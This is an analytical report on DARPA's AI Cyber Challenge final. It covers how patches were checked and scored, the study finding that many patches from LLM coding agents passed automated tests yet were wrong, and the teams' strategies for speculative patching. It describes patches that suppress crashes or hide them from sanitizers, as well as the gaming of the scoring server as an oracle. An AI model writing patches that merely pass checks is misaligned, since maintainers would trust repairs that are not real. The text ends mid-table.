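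Another rule covered patches that keep the sanitizer from detecting the error. A patch might move the faulty code into a separate process, where the harness can't detect the crash. In Java, it might add a Security Manager, a component that blocks certain actions, without fixing the flaw. DARPA classed these patches as malicious, along with those that add new functionality or try to score without fixing anything. Systems that used them could be disqualified.

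No simple test can enforce these rules, because the same edit can be legitimate in one place and a trick in another. Deleting one call that releases memory may be the right repair for a double free, but deleting every such call is never the right repair. The guide therefore provided for human review of patches after the round, "to assess quality and integrity". However, the scoring formula gave zero only to patches that broke a rule, failed to apply, build or pass the tests, or repaired no known bug. A patch that followed the rules but was wrong in a way no test exposed met the formula's conditions for full credit.

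### Patches that passed and were still wrong

A semantically incorrect patch passes every automatic check but either does not properly fix the bug or changes what the program does. To find out how common such patches are, Zhang and colleagues ran two patching agents on all 63 planted bugs. In these agents, a language model reads code, edits it, and responds to the results. One was Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, and the other was MultiRetrieval, a minimal agent specialised in security patches and one of the eight in Team Atlanta's Atlantis. Both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025.

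The researchers gave the agents a working PoV and the sanitizer's report for every bug, so that the experiment tested only repair. Each agent attempted each bug in three separate runs. A patch had to build, stop the PoV from crashing the program, and pass the functional tests. Two reviewers then independently examined the patches that passed. The model queries cost $341 in total, and the manual review took two person-weeks.

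| Agent | Passed every automatic check | Semantically incorrect | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 53 | 20 (38 per cent) | 33 |
| MultiRetrieval | 57 | 26 (46 per cent) | 31 |

Zhang and colleagues describe these as counts of patches, but they look like counts of bugs. The last column, the difference between the first two, equals the number of bugs that each agent patched correctly, according to the paper. Each bug therefore seems to count once, with its three runs pooled. This is lenient, because a bug counted as correctly patched if at least one of the three runs produced a correct patch.

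By the automatic checks alone, Claude Code repaired 84 per cent of the planted bugs and MultiRetrieval repaired 90 per cent. After manual review, the figures fell to 52 per cent for Claude Code and 49 per cent for MultiRetrieval. The gaps between the two agents are too small to rank them.

The final's own check might have caught some of these patches. Zhang and colleagues mention replaying PoVs but do not say whether they used the full set from every team. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is also an old model by now. They also note striking results in bug finding and repair from models released in early 2026, so current agents probably write fewer wrong patches, but a better model does not change what the tests cover.

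One group of wrong patches suppressed the crash without repairing its cause. For bugs that made a program loop forever, a common mistake was to cap the number of repetitions. This removes the timeout but leaves the faulty logic in place, and a legitimate file that needs more repetitions may no longer work. The invented parser allows a similar mistake. If a programmer makes the buffer one byte larger, the stray read lands inside it and AddressSanitizer reports no error. No variant PoV would crash the program, but the parser would still accept malformed records and add a meaningless byte to the name.

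Other patches were incomplete. One of the bugs planted in PDFBox let an XML document make the program load external resources. An agent tightened the XML parser's settings but omitted an essential one. In systemd, the planted double free came from a faulty memory function. An agent corrected the pointer at one call site but did not fix the function itself.

A third group of patches removed the bug but changed what the program did. The planted bug in the image library libavif was a read beyond the end of a buffer. Image formats of this kind often store brightness for every pixel but colour more coarsely, so the program has to combine colour information from neighbouring pixels to produce the red, green and blue values that a screen needs. One patch stopped the bad read but handled the neighbours wrongly, so pixels at the edge of the picture had the wrong colour. Neither the PoV nor the functional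 tests revealed this. A test would have had to compare the edge pixels with their correct values.

The other example comes from Apache Commons Compress, a Java library for archives such as ZIP and TAR files. An archive can contain symbolic links, which are files that point to another location. A malicious archive can use one to overwrite files outside the folder where the user is unpacking it. The proper repair works out where each link leads, refuses it if the target is outside the folder, and otherwise writes the link unchanged. One patch worked out the full location but then wrote that location into the link. For example, a link to "../images/logo.png" would become "/home/ann/unpacked/images/logo.png". The new link would work until Ann moved the folder or copied it to another computer, and then it would point to nothing. A test that unpacks an archive and opens the linked file would pass.

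Some patches introduced new bugs. In shadowsocks-libev, an extra "break" statement made part of the encoding logic unreachable. In systemd, an agent removed a call that releases memory, which fixed the double free but created a memory leak. DARPA's example of a forbidden patch was a larger version of this repair, though nothing suggests that the agent was trying to cheat.

The last group came from a lack of knowledge about the software's field. Wireshark reads network packets, which often include a field giving their own length. The program also stores lengths it has verified, and some patches used the length given in the packet where they should have used the verified one. Trusting an unverified length also causes the bug in the invented parser.

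Running other teams' PoVs against the patched program, or fuzzing it for a few minutes, could reveal an incomplete fix or a new memory error. These tests would not reveal the wrong colours in libavif or the altered links in Commons Compress, because sanitizers are not designed to detect such errors.

### What the finalists' accuracy figures measure

Zhang and colleagues also give each finalist's patch accuracy, which ranges from 23.3 to 100 per cent. These figures come from the official scoring, not from a manual review.

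| System | Patches counted | Accuracy (per cent) | Patched without a PoV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artiphishell | 11 | 100 | no |
| Atlantis | 37 | 83.8 | no |
| Buttercup | 24 | 79.2 | no |
| BugBuster | 4 | 75.0 | no |
| Lacrosse | 3 | 33.3 | yes |
| RoboDuck | 63 | 31.7 | yes |
| FuzzingBrain | 60 | 23.3 | yes |

The paper presents them by scoring category, next to each team's accuracy penalty. The points are also consistent with the accurate patches being the credited ones. A credited patch earned between three and six points, depending on when it arrived, and dividing each team's total patch points by its number of accurate patches gives between 4.7 and 5.5 for every team.

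Under the official rules, a patch could be inaccurate because it did not build, because it repaired no known bug, or because the organisers had credited another of the system's patches for the same bug. None of these is the same as being semantically incorrect. Zhang and colleagues use the figures to suggest that finalists produced semantically incorrect patches mostly at lower rates than the two agents, but the two measures are not comparable. The agents' 38 and 46 per cent are failure rates among patches that had passed the automatic checks, while the finalists' figures largely reflect patches that failed those checks or were surplus. The manual review described in the paper covered only the two agents' patches, so it is unknown how many of the finalists' credited patches were semantically incorrect. The same uncertainty applies to DARPA's total of 43 planted bugs patched.

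The three systems with the lowest accuracy are also the three that sometimes submitted patches without a PoV. Trail of Bits similarly counted itself, Shellphish and Team Atlanta as the conservative teams on patching. But patching without a PoV was probably not the main reason for the low accuracy. Zhang and colleagues trace RoboDuck's and FuzzingBrain's results to bursts of invalid submissions on one or two challenges, and suggest that the two systems generated patches in parallel without removing enough duplicates. Lacrosse submitted only three patches, too few to say much about its accuracy.

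Artiphishell's perfect record is similarly limited because it covers 11 patches. The system fuzzed each patched program for five minutes before submitting the patch. Zhang and colleagues attribute the record to this strict filtering and to the particular challenges the system patched, and do not conclude that it had solved the problem of semantic correctness. They note that the more accurate systems tended to test patches on several PoVs, fuzz the patched program, or have a language model reflect on the patch. Fuzzing and extra PoVs are further automatic checks for crashes. A language model that reads the patch could in principle notice a wrong colour or an altered link, but this would be a judgment rather than a test result.

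### Comparison with other measurements

Failure rates in other recent work on automated repair look similar or worse, but most of them measure failures that tests detect, not the undetected failures that Zhang and colleagues measured.

*PATCHEVAL* (2025) checks repairs of 230 real vulnerabilities mainly by running security and functionality tests, much as AIxCC did, though it also compares patches with the developers' own fixes. The best system repaired 53 of the vulnerabilities, or 23 per cent, according to these checks. This result does not measure how many of the 53 repairs a careful reader would reject.

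*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) studies flaws in applications that pass a language model's output on to other software. On average, 72.3 per cent of the patches passed either the security tests or the functional tests, but not both. In one case, a chatbot interface displayed the model's HTML without sanitising it, which let an attacker plant code in the page. Many patches filtered the text for suspicious patterns. Such a filter can miss an attack worded differently and reject harmless text that looks similar. The careless parser patch fails in the same two ways, since it misses 3, A, l and rejects "Anna".

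*Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (2025) summarises results from Bui and colleagues on older repair tools. Those tools produced a testable patch for only about 20 per cent of real vulnerabilities, and about 44 per cent of those patches fixed the problem without breaking anything. The remaining 56 per cent is close to the rates from Zhang and colleagues, but those rates are for patches that had already passed, not for all testable patches.

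| Source | Starting group | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Bugs with a patch that passed the build, PoV and functional tests | 38 and 46 per cent, on manual review |
| Bui and colleagues | Testable patches from older tools | About 56 per cent |
| *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* | Generated patches | 72 per cent passed only one of the two kinds of test |
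| *PATCHEVAL* | Real vulnerabilities, best system | 77 per cent not repaired |

The last two rows show that running the tests is worthwhile because it removes many bad patches that a system might otherwise submit. Only the first row gives an error rate for the patches that remain, and that rate comes from two agents, one model and 63 bugs that people planted. Real bugs could be harder or easier to repair.

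Researchers have tried two ways of making the check stricter. The first is to test patches against working exploits. *VulnRepairEval* (2025) argues that unit tests or a minimal PoV do not prove that a patch prevents exploitation. It runs exploits for 23 known vulnerabilities in Python software against the original and patched programs in separate containers. This tests security better than checking that the program no longer crashes, and it resembles the standard of proof in the Cyber Grand Challenge. But it requires a working exploit, which nobody has for a newly found bug, and a patch that blocks the exploit could still get an image's edge colours wrong.

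The other way is to have people read the patches. *Repairing vulnerabilities without invisible hands* (2025) had reviewers inspect a random sample of patches that had passed the build, regression and PoV tests, and sort them into correct, partially correct and wrong. "Partially correct" meant that the patch fixed the vulnerability but broke the program's functionality, as the libavif and Commons Compress patches did. Reading a sample takes much less work than reading every patch, and it would have suited a contest in which seven systems submitted about 200 patches that counted. It can estimate how many credited patches are wrong, but it can't correct the scores of patches outside the sample.

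## How points were computed and what they encouraged

DARPA turned the results of these checks into points, reduced the points for lateness and inaccuracy, and added them up over all the challenges. A team could work out from the size of these reductions how sure it needed to be before submitting a patch, and in many cases it did not need to be sure at all.

### Points for one challenge

DARPA gave each system a separate score for each challenge:

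challenge score = AM × (PoV points + patch points + SARIF points + bundle points)

AM is the accuracy multiplier, a factor between 0 and 1. A PoV had a base value of 2 points, a patch 6 and a SARIF assessment 1. According to Zhang and colleagues, the organisers set these values by how much work a submission would save a developer. A patch fixes the vulnerability, a PoV only proves that it exists, and a SARIF assessment, which judges someone else's warning, is partly a matter of opinion. When DARPA (2025) announced the rules, it said that patching would count three times as much as finding.

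Points for these three kinds of submission also depended on when they arrived:

time factor = 0.5 + time remaining ÷ (2 × length of the window)

The factor fell steadily from 1 when the window opened to 0.5 at the deadline. For a SARIF report, the window opened when the organisers sent the report out. In a six-hour delta scan, a patch lost half a point per hour and a PoV lost a sixth of a point per hour. In a full scan, both lost value half as fast.

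A correct bundle earned half the combined points of its PoV and patch. If it also included the matching SARIF report, it earned a bonus of 1 point for pairing the report with a PoV, 2 for pairing it with a patch, and 3 for both. A bundle could therefore earn at most 7 points, or 4 if the organisers had sent no report about the bug. Bundles had no time factor of their own, and a system could change or delete them until the deadline.

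A wrong bundle lost points. Zhang and colleagues give the range of bundle scores as −7 to 7, but under DARPA's guide a wrong bundle forfeited the SARIF bonus, so the largest possible loss was 4 points.

Bundles increased the reward for proving a vulnerability as well as patching it. A patch alone earned at most 6 points, while a patch with a PoV and a correct bundle earned up to 12. A PoV worth 2 points by itself could therefore add 6 for a system that already had the patch. Team Atlanta earned 136.2 of its 392.8 points from bundles.

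### The accuracy multiplier

The accuracy multiplier depended on r, the share of accurate submissions among those that counted as either accurate or inaccurate on that challenge:

AM = 1 − (1 − r)^4

Because of the fourth power, the penalty starts tiny and grows steeply as accuracy falls. At 90 per cent accuracy a system lost about 0.01 per cent of its points on the challenge, at 50 per cent it lost 6 per cent, and at 25 per cent it lost 32 per cent. Zhang and colleagues write that the organisers wanted to discourage impractical strategies while leaving teams room to experiment.

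Some submissions did not affect r at all. The table summarises the rules in DARPA's guide.

| Submission | Accurate | Inaccurate | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoV | The last working PoV for each bug | Crash does not reproduce | Other working PoVs for the same bug; crashes that are only the harness's fault |
| Patch | Selected for credit | Does not apply or build, repairs no known bug, breaks a rule, or is surplus | Builds but fails the functional tests |
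| SARIF assessment | The last verdict, if correct | A wrong verdict, or one that the system later replaced | None |
| Bundle | Correct, one per bug | Incorrect or duplicate | None |

Badly formatted submissions and server-side errors were also neutral. DARPA saw no need to penalise badly formatted submissions because a system could gain nothing from them.

### A worked example

Suppose a system is given the invented parser in a delta scan. An hour and a half into the six-hour window, it submits the bytes 4, A, n, n as a PoV. Three quarters of the window remains, so the time factor is 0.5 + 0.75 ÷ 2 = 0.875, and the PoV earns 2 × 0.875 = 1.75 points. Three hours into the window, it submits a correct patch, which earns 6 × 0.75 = 4.5 points. It then bundles the two, which earns another half of their combined value, 3.125 points. All three submissions are accurate, so AM is 1 and the challenge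 score is 1.75 + 4.5 + 3.125 = 9.375.

If the system had also made three wrong submissions, r would be 3 ÷ 6, AM would be 0.9375, and the score would fall to 8.79. With nine wrong submissions, r would be 3 ÷ 12, AM would be 0.684, and the score would be 6.41.

A system that made nine errors on this one challenge would thus lose almost 3 points, while one that made a single error on each of nine such challenges would lose only 0.33 points in total. The rules penalized repeated errors on one challenge much more heavily than the same number spread across several, because the multiplier applied to each challenge separately and hardly changed for a single error.

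A failed patch lowered the score more if the system had put it in a bundle. Suppose the parser patch does not stop the crash. The patch earns nothing and the bundle loses half the PoV's value, 0.875 points. Two of the three submissions are inaccurate, so AM is 0.80 and the score is 0.70. The system would have scored 1.75 by submitting only the PoV, or 1.64 by submitting the PoV and patch without the bundle.

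### The price of a guess

The example also shows how little a wrong guess lowered the score. Suppose the system flags a possible second bug in the same code, cannot trigger it, and submits a patch for it just before the deadline. A correct patch earns 3 points, while a wrong one reduces r to 3 ÷ 4 and the score by 0.04 points. Guessing therefore raises the expected score if the patch has more than about a 1.2 per cent chance of being right.

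The required chance rises as errors accumulate, but not by much. The table extends the example. In each row, the next submission is a blind patch at the deadline.

| Wrong submissions so far | Score | Chance at which another blind patch breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.38 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 9.34 | 6.3% |
| 2 | 9.14 | 10.1% |
| 3 | 8.79 | 11.5% |
| 4 | 8.38 | 11.8% |
| 9 | 6.41 | 9.2% |

The threshold peaks at about 12 per cent, then falls because the system has fewer points left to lose and a correct patch also improves its accuracy. A system whose guesses were right 20 per cent of the time would have gained on average by guessing at every suspected bug, while one whose guesses were right 5 per cent of the time should have stopped guessing after its first error.

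These figures assume that the system's other submissions on the challenge are all correct, that each guess concerns a different bug, and that the team wants to maximise its average points. The chance of success is the chance that the bug exists, that the patch stops every PoV in the bug's set and passes the functional tests, and that somebody holds a PoV for the bug. Without a PoV, even a correct patch counts as inaccurate. The organisers held PoVs for all the planted bugs, but for a zero-day, the guess depended on another team having found it or on the same system finding a PoV later.

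The break-even chance rises or falls with the assumptions. It would be 3.5 per cent if the system had scored only the PoV. If the system had no points on the challenge, a wrong guess would not lower its score, and even nine wrong patches followed by a correct one at the deadline would earn about 1 point. A patch that failed the functional tests did not affect the score. A correct patch was worth more if submitted earlier, up to 6 points at the start of the window.

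The same calculation applied to SARIF reports. A system that guessed at random would be right about half the time, and a correct verdict earned between 0.5 and 1 point, so guessing was better than submitting no verdict.

### What the teams did

All seven teams submitted each distinct PoV as soon as they had it. They had little reason to wait, since the rules imposed almost no penalty for duplicates. Most teams sent the bulk of their submissions in the first quarter of the window. On average, teams submitted SARIF verdicts after 5.6 per cent of the available time and bundles after 35.8 per cent. Bundles came later because they had to refer to other submissions.

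Some teams spent more on computing to work faster. Theori (2025) explains that RoboDuck gave each suspected bug to three PoV-writing agents at once, each with a different language model, and stopped the others when one succeeded. RoboDuck also started work on the patch at the same time. This was expensive, but spending was not part of the scoring formula as long as a team stayed within its budget. DARPA considered recognising systems that used resources efficiently, but only with honours outside the score.

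Teams disagreed most about patches for bugs they could not trigger. The three systems that submitted such patches all held them back for a time:

- RoboDuck waited at least 45 minutes and also took into account how well its PoV-based patches had done. Its earliest guesses could earn about 5.6 points in a delta scan.
- FuzzingBrain waited until half the window had passed, when a patch was worth at most 4.5 points. Sheng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain*, add that it sent no more than three such patches per challenge.
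- Lacrosse waited until 30 minutes before the deadline, when a patch was worth about 3.25 points in a delta scan.

Waiting gave a system time to find a PoV, which it could use to test the patch. It could then also earn points for the PoV and the bundle. By the formula alone, though, a system lost only a few hundredths of a point for a wrong early guess in a challenge like the worked example, while the three hours that FuzzingBrain waited in a delta scan reduced the score for a correct guess by 1.5 points.

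Before the results came out, Trail of Bits reported from an interview that Theori had built a mathematical model for this decision and allowed up to two speculative patches for each patch backed by a PoV. That ratio looks reasonable under the formula. If each confirmed bug came with an accurate PoV, patch and bundle, two incorrect speculative patches per bug would lower r to 3 ÷ 5 and reduce the score by only 2.6 per cent.

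Before the final, Team Atlanta took the opposite view and switched off its system's ability to patch without a PoV. In *ATLANTIS*, the team writes that false submissions "significantly degrade" the score. That was true of repeated errors on one challenge and of failed bundles, but an occasional wrong patch lowered the score very little. Team Atlanta lost only 0.4 points to inaccuracy in the whole final. It may have given up some correct patches to keep the loss low, but their number is unknown because the system never submitted them.

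Surplus patches were the other concern. BugBuster recalculated its smallest sufficient set of patches every hour, and Atlantis, Buttercup and Artiphishell did so whenever a new PoV arrived. Buttercup also rebuilt its bundles when new PoVs arrived, according to Trail of Bits. FuzzingBrain instead limited itself to five patches per bug and discarded near-identical ones. If it sent all five and the organisers credited one, the other four would be inaccurate. Even with an accurate PoV and bundle, it would then lose 10.7 per cent of its points for the challenge.

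A system had reason to submit more than one patch, because it could not know whether its first would stop its rivals' PoVs. A second patch that repaired the bug differently could protect up to 6 points and a bundle with little downside.

Artiphishell was too cautious in waiting an hour before submitting each patch. In a delta scan, the wait lost it half a point on the patch and a quarter of a point on the bundle, whereas a surplus patch in the worked example lowered the score by 0.04. Submitting the first patch immediately and correcting it later would have been better unless that patch was almost certain to need replacing.

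PoVs also gave teams a way to lower each other's scores. A patch had to stop every PoV for its bug, so one unusual input could deny a rival its patch points and make its submission inaccurate. Trail of Bits says it tested its PoVs against existing patches and deliberately submitted ones that might break other teams' repairs. A later variant replaced the team's earlier PoV for scoring, so in a delta scan the team lost a sixth of a point per hour of delay, and half as much again if the PoV was in a bundle. This rivalry helped the organisers by making the check on patches stricter without using more of their resources.

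Inaccuracy changed the final ranking in one case. Theori lost 16.3 points to the multiplier and finished with 210.7, 8.7 points behind Trail of Bits, which lost only 0.6. If neither team had been penalized, Theori would have come second, by 227.0 points to 220.0, and won $3 million instead of $1.5 million. Avoiding a little over half of its own penalty would have been enough.

Theori's speculative patches may have gained it more points than they lost, but how many they earned is not known. Just under half of its counted submissions were inaccurate, yet it lost only 7.2 per cent of its points. Its two-to-one ratio would explain a loss of 2.6 per cent, and its bursts of invalid submissions on a few challenges probably account for much of the difference. Its accuracy was also lowered by 21 PoVs that did not reproduce, which were unrelated to the speculative patches.

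The low patch accuracy of RoboDuck and FuzzingBrain is therefore a poor measure of how well they could repair bugs, because it partly reflects the size of DARPA's penalty for errors. With a larger penalty, the same systems would probably have submitted fewer patches and looked more accurate.

### The semifinal's formula

Guessing was much harder in the semifinal. A system had to find a bug before it could patch it, and DARPA computed one score for the whole contest, not one per challenge:

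team score = DM × AM × f(discovery points, repair points)

DM, the diversity multiplier, rewarded systems that handled many types of flaw. It started at 1 and reached 2 for a system that found and patched every type in the contest. The scale was logarithmic, so the first types counted most. In a contest with seven types, finding and patching one would give a multiplier of 1.33, and three would give 1.67. DARPA dropped the multiplier for the final, so a system could concentrate on one type of flaw without a separate penalty.

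Each bug was worth one discovery point and one repair point, but the function f gave discovery diminishing returns:

f = α × log10(1 + discovery points ÷ α) + β × repair points

The constants α and β set the balance between discoveries and patches. If α were 10, for example, the first ten discoveries would add 3.0 to the score and the next ten only 1.8, while every patch would add the same amount. DARPA wanted teams to concentrate on repair and also made the number of successful patches the first tie-breaker.

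The semifinal's accuracy multiplier depended on the number of inaccurate submissions, not their share. It followed an S-shaped curve that started at 1, stayed high for the first few errors and then fell steeply. Because it applied to the total score, many errors on one project also reduced the points from every other project. Duplicate PoVs and second attempts at patching the same bug also counted as inaccurate.

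After a crash disabled Lacrosse's central scheduler in the final, the system's only output was more than 1,200 PoVs for a single planted bug. One counted and the rest were neutral, so its PoV accuracy was 100 per cent. Under the semifinal rules, each one after the first would have counted as an error.

### Keeping the server from becoming an oracle

A competing system could have used the server that marked submissions as an oracle, sending it one candidate after another and keeping whatever it accepted instead of testing its own work. DARPA raised this concern in both guides. The final's multiplier was meant to counter any points gained from wrong submissions, "disincentivizing any brute-force or oracle approaches".

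In the semifinal, a system had to name a commit with each PoV. A system with a crashing input could have submitted it with each commit in turn until one was right, but the accuracy multiplier discouraged this because every rejection counted against the system's accuracy. For patches, DARPA did not reveal whether a repair had worked, so systems could not learn from trying variations. Systems also had to find a bug before patching it, so they could not use patches to search for bugs.

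In the final, the server revealed more, because it reported the results of the functional tests. Failing them did not affect accuracy, so using them as an oracle lowered the score only through the time factor, which in a delta scan took off half a point per hour of revision. The more important result, whether a patch stopped everybody's PoVs, came only after the deadline. A system could still send several patches and hope that one would pass, but it could not use that result for one patch to improve the next.

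DARPA scored only a system's last verdict on each SARIF report and counted earlier ones as inaccurate. This prevented systems from covering both possible answers by sending one verdict and then the other.

DARPA supplemented the scoring formula with rules against gaming it. It prohibited models that worked as a lookup table from known projects to likely vulnerabilities and then submitted answers by brute force. In a more general rule, "No Gaming the Scoring Algorithm", DARPA acknowledged that the design might contain loopholes and said that exploiting them "without addressing vulnerabilities" violated the spirit of the competition. Teams that broke either rule risked disqualification. The rules did allow blind patches for suspected bugs.

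## Judgements the competition could not settle by running code

The organisers also asked for, or considered rewarding, work that could not be scored by running code, or could be scored only in part. This could include judging whether a warning about a piece of code was true, writing a patch that a maintainer would want, looking for bugs in code that no harness reached, or explaining what the system had found.

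### Judging someone else's warning

Static-analysis tools often warn about bugs that do not exist, so someone has to sort the real warnings from the false ones. The organisers of the final sent out 13 warnings as SARIF reports, eight of them valid and five invalid.

Under DARPA's guide, a report was correct if the problem it described existed at the place it named. A different bug nearby did not count. DARPA also told teams that every correct report would describe a crash that a harness could reach and a sanitizer would catch. This made correct reports easier to confirm than many everyday warnings, which may concern code that no harness reaches.

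Suppose a system receives two reports about the invented parser, one of a read past the end of its buffer when it loads a name, and the other of a write past the end. Running the parser on the bytes 4, A, n, n confirms the first report in seconds. The second is false, so no input will confirm it, but a failed search doesn't refute it either, because a fuzzer can try only a tiny fraction of the more than 10^24 possible ten-byte records. To reject the second report, a system has to read the code and reason about it.

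The organisers faced the same asymmetry when they labelled the reports. For the valid reports, they had PoVs that they withheld from the systems. AIxCC's archive entry for a challenge based on Apache POI, a Java library for Microsoft Office files, links the report to one of the organisers' own vulnerability files. For the invalid reports, they had only their knowledge of the code. These reports were so specific that it seems unlikely any described a real bug by accident. It was still possible, particularly since four of the five concerned curl or Wireshark, and both projects turned out to contain zero-days.

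### What the verdicts show

The seven systems based their verdicts on different evidence. The table combines accuracy figures from Zhang and colleagues with points from the closing scoreboard, which DARPA published in Carney's *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*. The points do not include the accuracy multiplier.

| System | Main basis for a verdict | Right | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
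| BugBuster | Language model, with PoVs if it was unsure | 10 of 13 | 9.80 |
| Artiphishell | Language model | 9 of 13 | 8.47 |
| FuzzingBrain | Matching PoV, with a language model as fallback | 7 of 7 | 6.52 |
| Atlantis | Matching PoV | 6 of 8 | 5.99 |
| RoboDuck | Its own list of suspected bugs | At least 5 | 4.97 |
| Buttercup | Matching PoV | 1 of 1 | 1.00 |
| Lacrosse | Language model | None | 0.00 |

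Atlantis, Buttercup and FuzzingBrain answered "correct" when they had a PoV that matched the report and otherwise mostly gave no answer. FuzzingBrain could also answer "correct" based on a language model's assessment, but never "incorrect". This approach could earn at most eight of the 13 points, because it had no way to reject a report. It also left false warnings, which waste developers' time, unresolved because they never produce a crash.

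A system that had found a crash still had to decide whether the report described the same bug. Atlantis twice wrongly matched genuine PoVs to invalid reports. At least four of the five invalid reports belonged to challenges that also contained a planted bug, so a system could easily have a real crash from the same project. Buttercup used fixed rules to compare the file, function and line in the stack trace with those in the report. Atlantis used a language model to judge the match from the crash log, the report and the surrounding code, plus the patch if there was one.

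BugBuster and Artiphishell first checked that the file and function named in the report existed, an easy way to catch careless fabrications. They then let a language model look up whatever code it needed and judge the report. BugBuster judged 10 of the 13 reports correctly and Artiphishell 9, more than any other team, but 13 reports are too few to show much. Guessing by coin flip would get at least nine right about 13 per cent of the time, and at least ten about 5 per cent of the time.

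A system that answered "correct" to every report without reading it would have been right eight times and, if it answered immediately, would have earned 8 points, more than five of the seven finalists did. BugBuster judged two more reports correctly than this system would have, and Artiphishell one more. The teams did not know how many reports would be valid, so none could have planned on this, but it shows that the score is weak evidence of a system's ability to tell true reports from false ones.

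RoboDuck compared each report with its own list of suspected bugs and answered "incorrect" if nothing matched, then changed the answer if it later found evidence for the report. This was reasonable because only the last verdict counted toward the score.

Some systems scored low because they stopped working early, rather than because they judged reports badly. The organisers released the challenges in seven phases, and six of the 13 reports came in the last two. Buttercup stopped working after the third phase and RoboDuck after the fourth. RoboDuck therefore earned its 4.97 points from the first seven reports and must have judged at least five of them correctly, a better rate than the table suggests. Lacrosse's zero is probably due more to its early crash than to its method.

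DARPA required a written justification with every verdict. The server rejected empty justifications, but the score depended only on whether the verdict matched the organisers' label, so a system could earn the point with a wrong reason or no real reason.

### Linking reports to crashes and patches

When a bundle included a report, the organisers could check its links by running code. A PoV matched the report if it triggered the same vulnerability as the organisers' withheld PoVs, and a patch matched if it repaired that vulnerability.

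| Contents of the bundle | Correct | Submitted |
|---|---|---|
| PoV and patch | 79 | 85 |
| PoV and SARIF report | 1 | 1 |
| Patch and SARIF report | 1 | 3 |
| All three | 10 | 10 |

The three bundles in the third row are too few to show that systems were bad at linking patches to written warnings. Zhang and colleagues also found that seven of the eight wrong bundles failed because the patch did not work, and only one was a true mismatch. So at least one of the two wrong pairings of a patch with a report contained a bad patch, whether or not it was matched to the right report.

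The lack of a PoV is still a plausible reason for the poor result. Systems usually wrote a patch in response to a crash, so they already knew which crash it addressed and could test the patch before submitting it. A patch paired only with a report had no crash to link it to or test it against. FuzzingBrain submitted two such patches, both wrong, and RoboDuck submitted one, which was right.

Linking a report to both a working PoV and a patch, which DARPA could check by execution, also earned at least three times as many points as a verdict on the same report. BugBuster, which assessed the reports most accurately, did not try to link them to anything.

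### Whether a maintainer would accept the patch

In the end, the organisers did not measure acceptability. In its 2023 draft, DARPA had listed it last among six "areas of excellence" and explained that the field had no widely accepted way to measure it.

The draft's stand-in, the 5 per cent bonus for passing linters, was small compared with the penalty for breaking a feature. A patch that broke one feature but passed the linters would have scored 0.525, against 1 for an untidy patch that broke nothing. More importantly, linters check little of what a maintainer cares about. The libavif patch that gave edge pixels the wrong colour might have earned the full bonus, and so might a patch that capped a faulty loop instead of repairing it. A maintainer wants to know whether the change is in the right place, whether it does too much, and whether someone will understand it in two years.

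DARPA's semifinal guide removed both the bonus and the area of excellence, leaving five areas, and reserved the right to bring the bonus back for the final, but DARPA did not do so. The final's goals included "quality patch generation", but DARPA described this as producing viable patches that do not break functionality, which is roughly what the functional tests already checked.

Unlike the SARIF reports, the bonus could have been scored automatically, because the organisers could have run linters on every patch. But the only measure DARPA had proposed was of style, so dropping it lost very little information about whether patches were acceptable.

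### Challenges without harnesses

Five of the 53 challenge projects in the final came without harnesses:

- OpenSSL, the widely used encryption library
- the kernel of FreeRTOS, an operating system for small devices
- lwIP, a compact implementation of internet protocols for similar devices
- jt808, Java software for communicating with vehicle-tracking units
- sms4j, a Java library for sending text messages

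To find bugs in these projects, a system first had to write its own entry point. DARPA classed the projects as "unscored research", made participation voluntary and set aside no extra budget. It also promised never to send them out at the same time as scored challenges, so that they would not divert systems from scored work. Teams could submit whatever they produced to a dedicated address on the competition's server.

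DARPA gave no explicit reason for not scoring harnesses the systems wrote themselves, but the rule that a bug had to crash the program through a supplied harness suggests one. A system that writes its own harness also decides what counts as legitimate use of the code, and a crash may show only that the harness passed a wrong length. With supplied harnesses, the organisers could settle such questions once for each harness, before the round. Scoring harnesses from seven systems would have required them to examine each one to see whether it called the code as real programs do, which a sanitizer cannot determine.

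At least one team prepared for challenges without harnesses, since Zhang and colleagues count one strategy for them among FuzzingBrain's 23. No team's results on the five such challenges are in the public record. DARPA's guide had said that teams' performance on this unscored research would appear in the competition archive. The archive includes the finalists' systems, the competition's server software and the scoring pipeline, but not these results, and Zhang and colleagues leave the five challenges out of their analysis.

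The archive offers SHERPA, a tool that generates harnesses for the parts of a program an attacker can reach, so the organisers clearly thought harness generation mattered. Zhang and colleagues list it among the areas a future contest could cover.

OpenSSL also appeared in the scored round as a separate challenge, with 30 harnesses and no planted bugs. According to AIxCC's page on that challenge, no team scored a PoV and the total awarded was zero. This is weak evidence that the code was free of bugs, because a search can miss bugs that exist, which is also why a failed search cannot refute a SARIF report.

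### Explanations, speed of patched programs, and the honours

Systems in the final could explain their findings by generating their own SARIF report about a bug, adding a plain-text description to a bundle, or giving a substantive justification for a verdict. None of these affected the score. DARPA planned to use the generated reports and bundle descriptions for "excellence metrics", which would lead to recognition outside the ranking. It said the abilities these metrics covered were either subjective to score or outside the focus of the final. It was also considering an excellence metric for how much a patch slowed the program down.

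DARPA does not seem to have given either kind of recognition in the end. Carney's closing presentation lists 14 honours, two for each team, and none is for the quality of an explanation or for the running speed of a patched program. Most are records or thresholds taken from the same data as the scores:

- 42-b3yond-6ug became "Czar of the SARIF" for the most correct assessments.
- Team Atlanta was "Bundle Baron" for the most scoring bundles.
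- Shellphish received "The Doctor is In" for a passing rate above 95 per cent on patches.
- Theori was "Thrifty" for spending the least per vulnerability patched.
- Trail of Bits was "LOC Ness Monster" for scoring with a patch of more than 300 lines.

The last of these seems at odds with the original aim of rewarding patches that maintainers would accept, since a long patch is usually harder to review. Shellphish's "Best Telemetry" award, for reporting what its system and its language models were doing, was the only honour that may have needed a judge's opinion.

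Unlike the other things it left unscored, DARPA could have measured the speed of a patched program by timing it before and after the patch. Choosing fair workloads and separating real slowdowns from noise would have taken extra work. DARPA left speed out of the score because it had other priorities.

### Where the points went

Adding up the closing scoreboard for all seven teams, before the accuracy multiplier, gives this division:

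| Source of points | Points | Share (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Patches | 534.2 | 42.4 |
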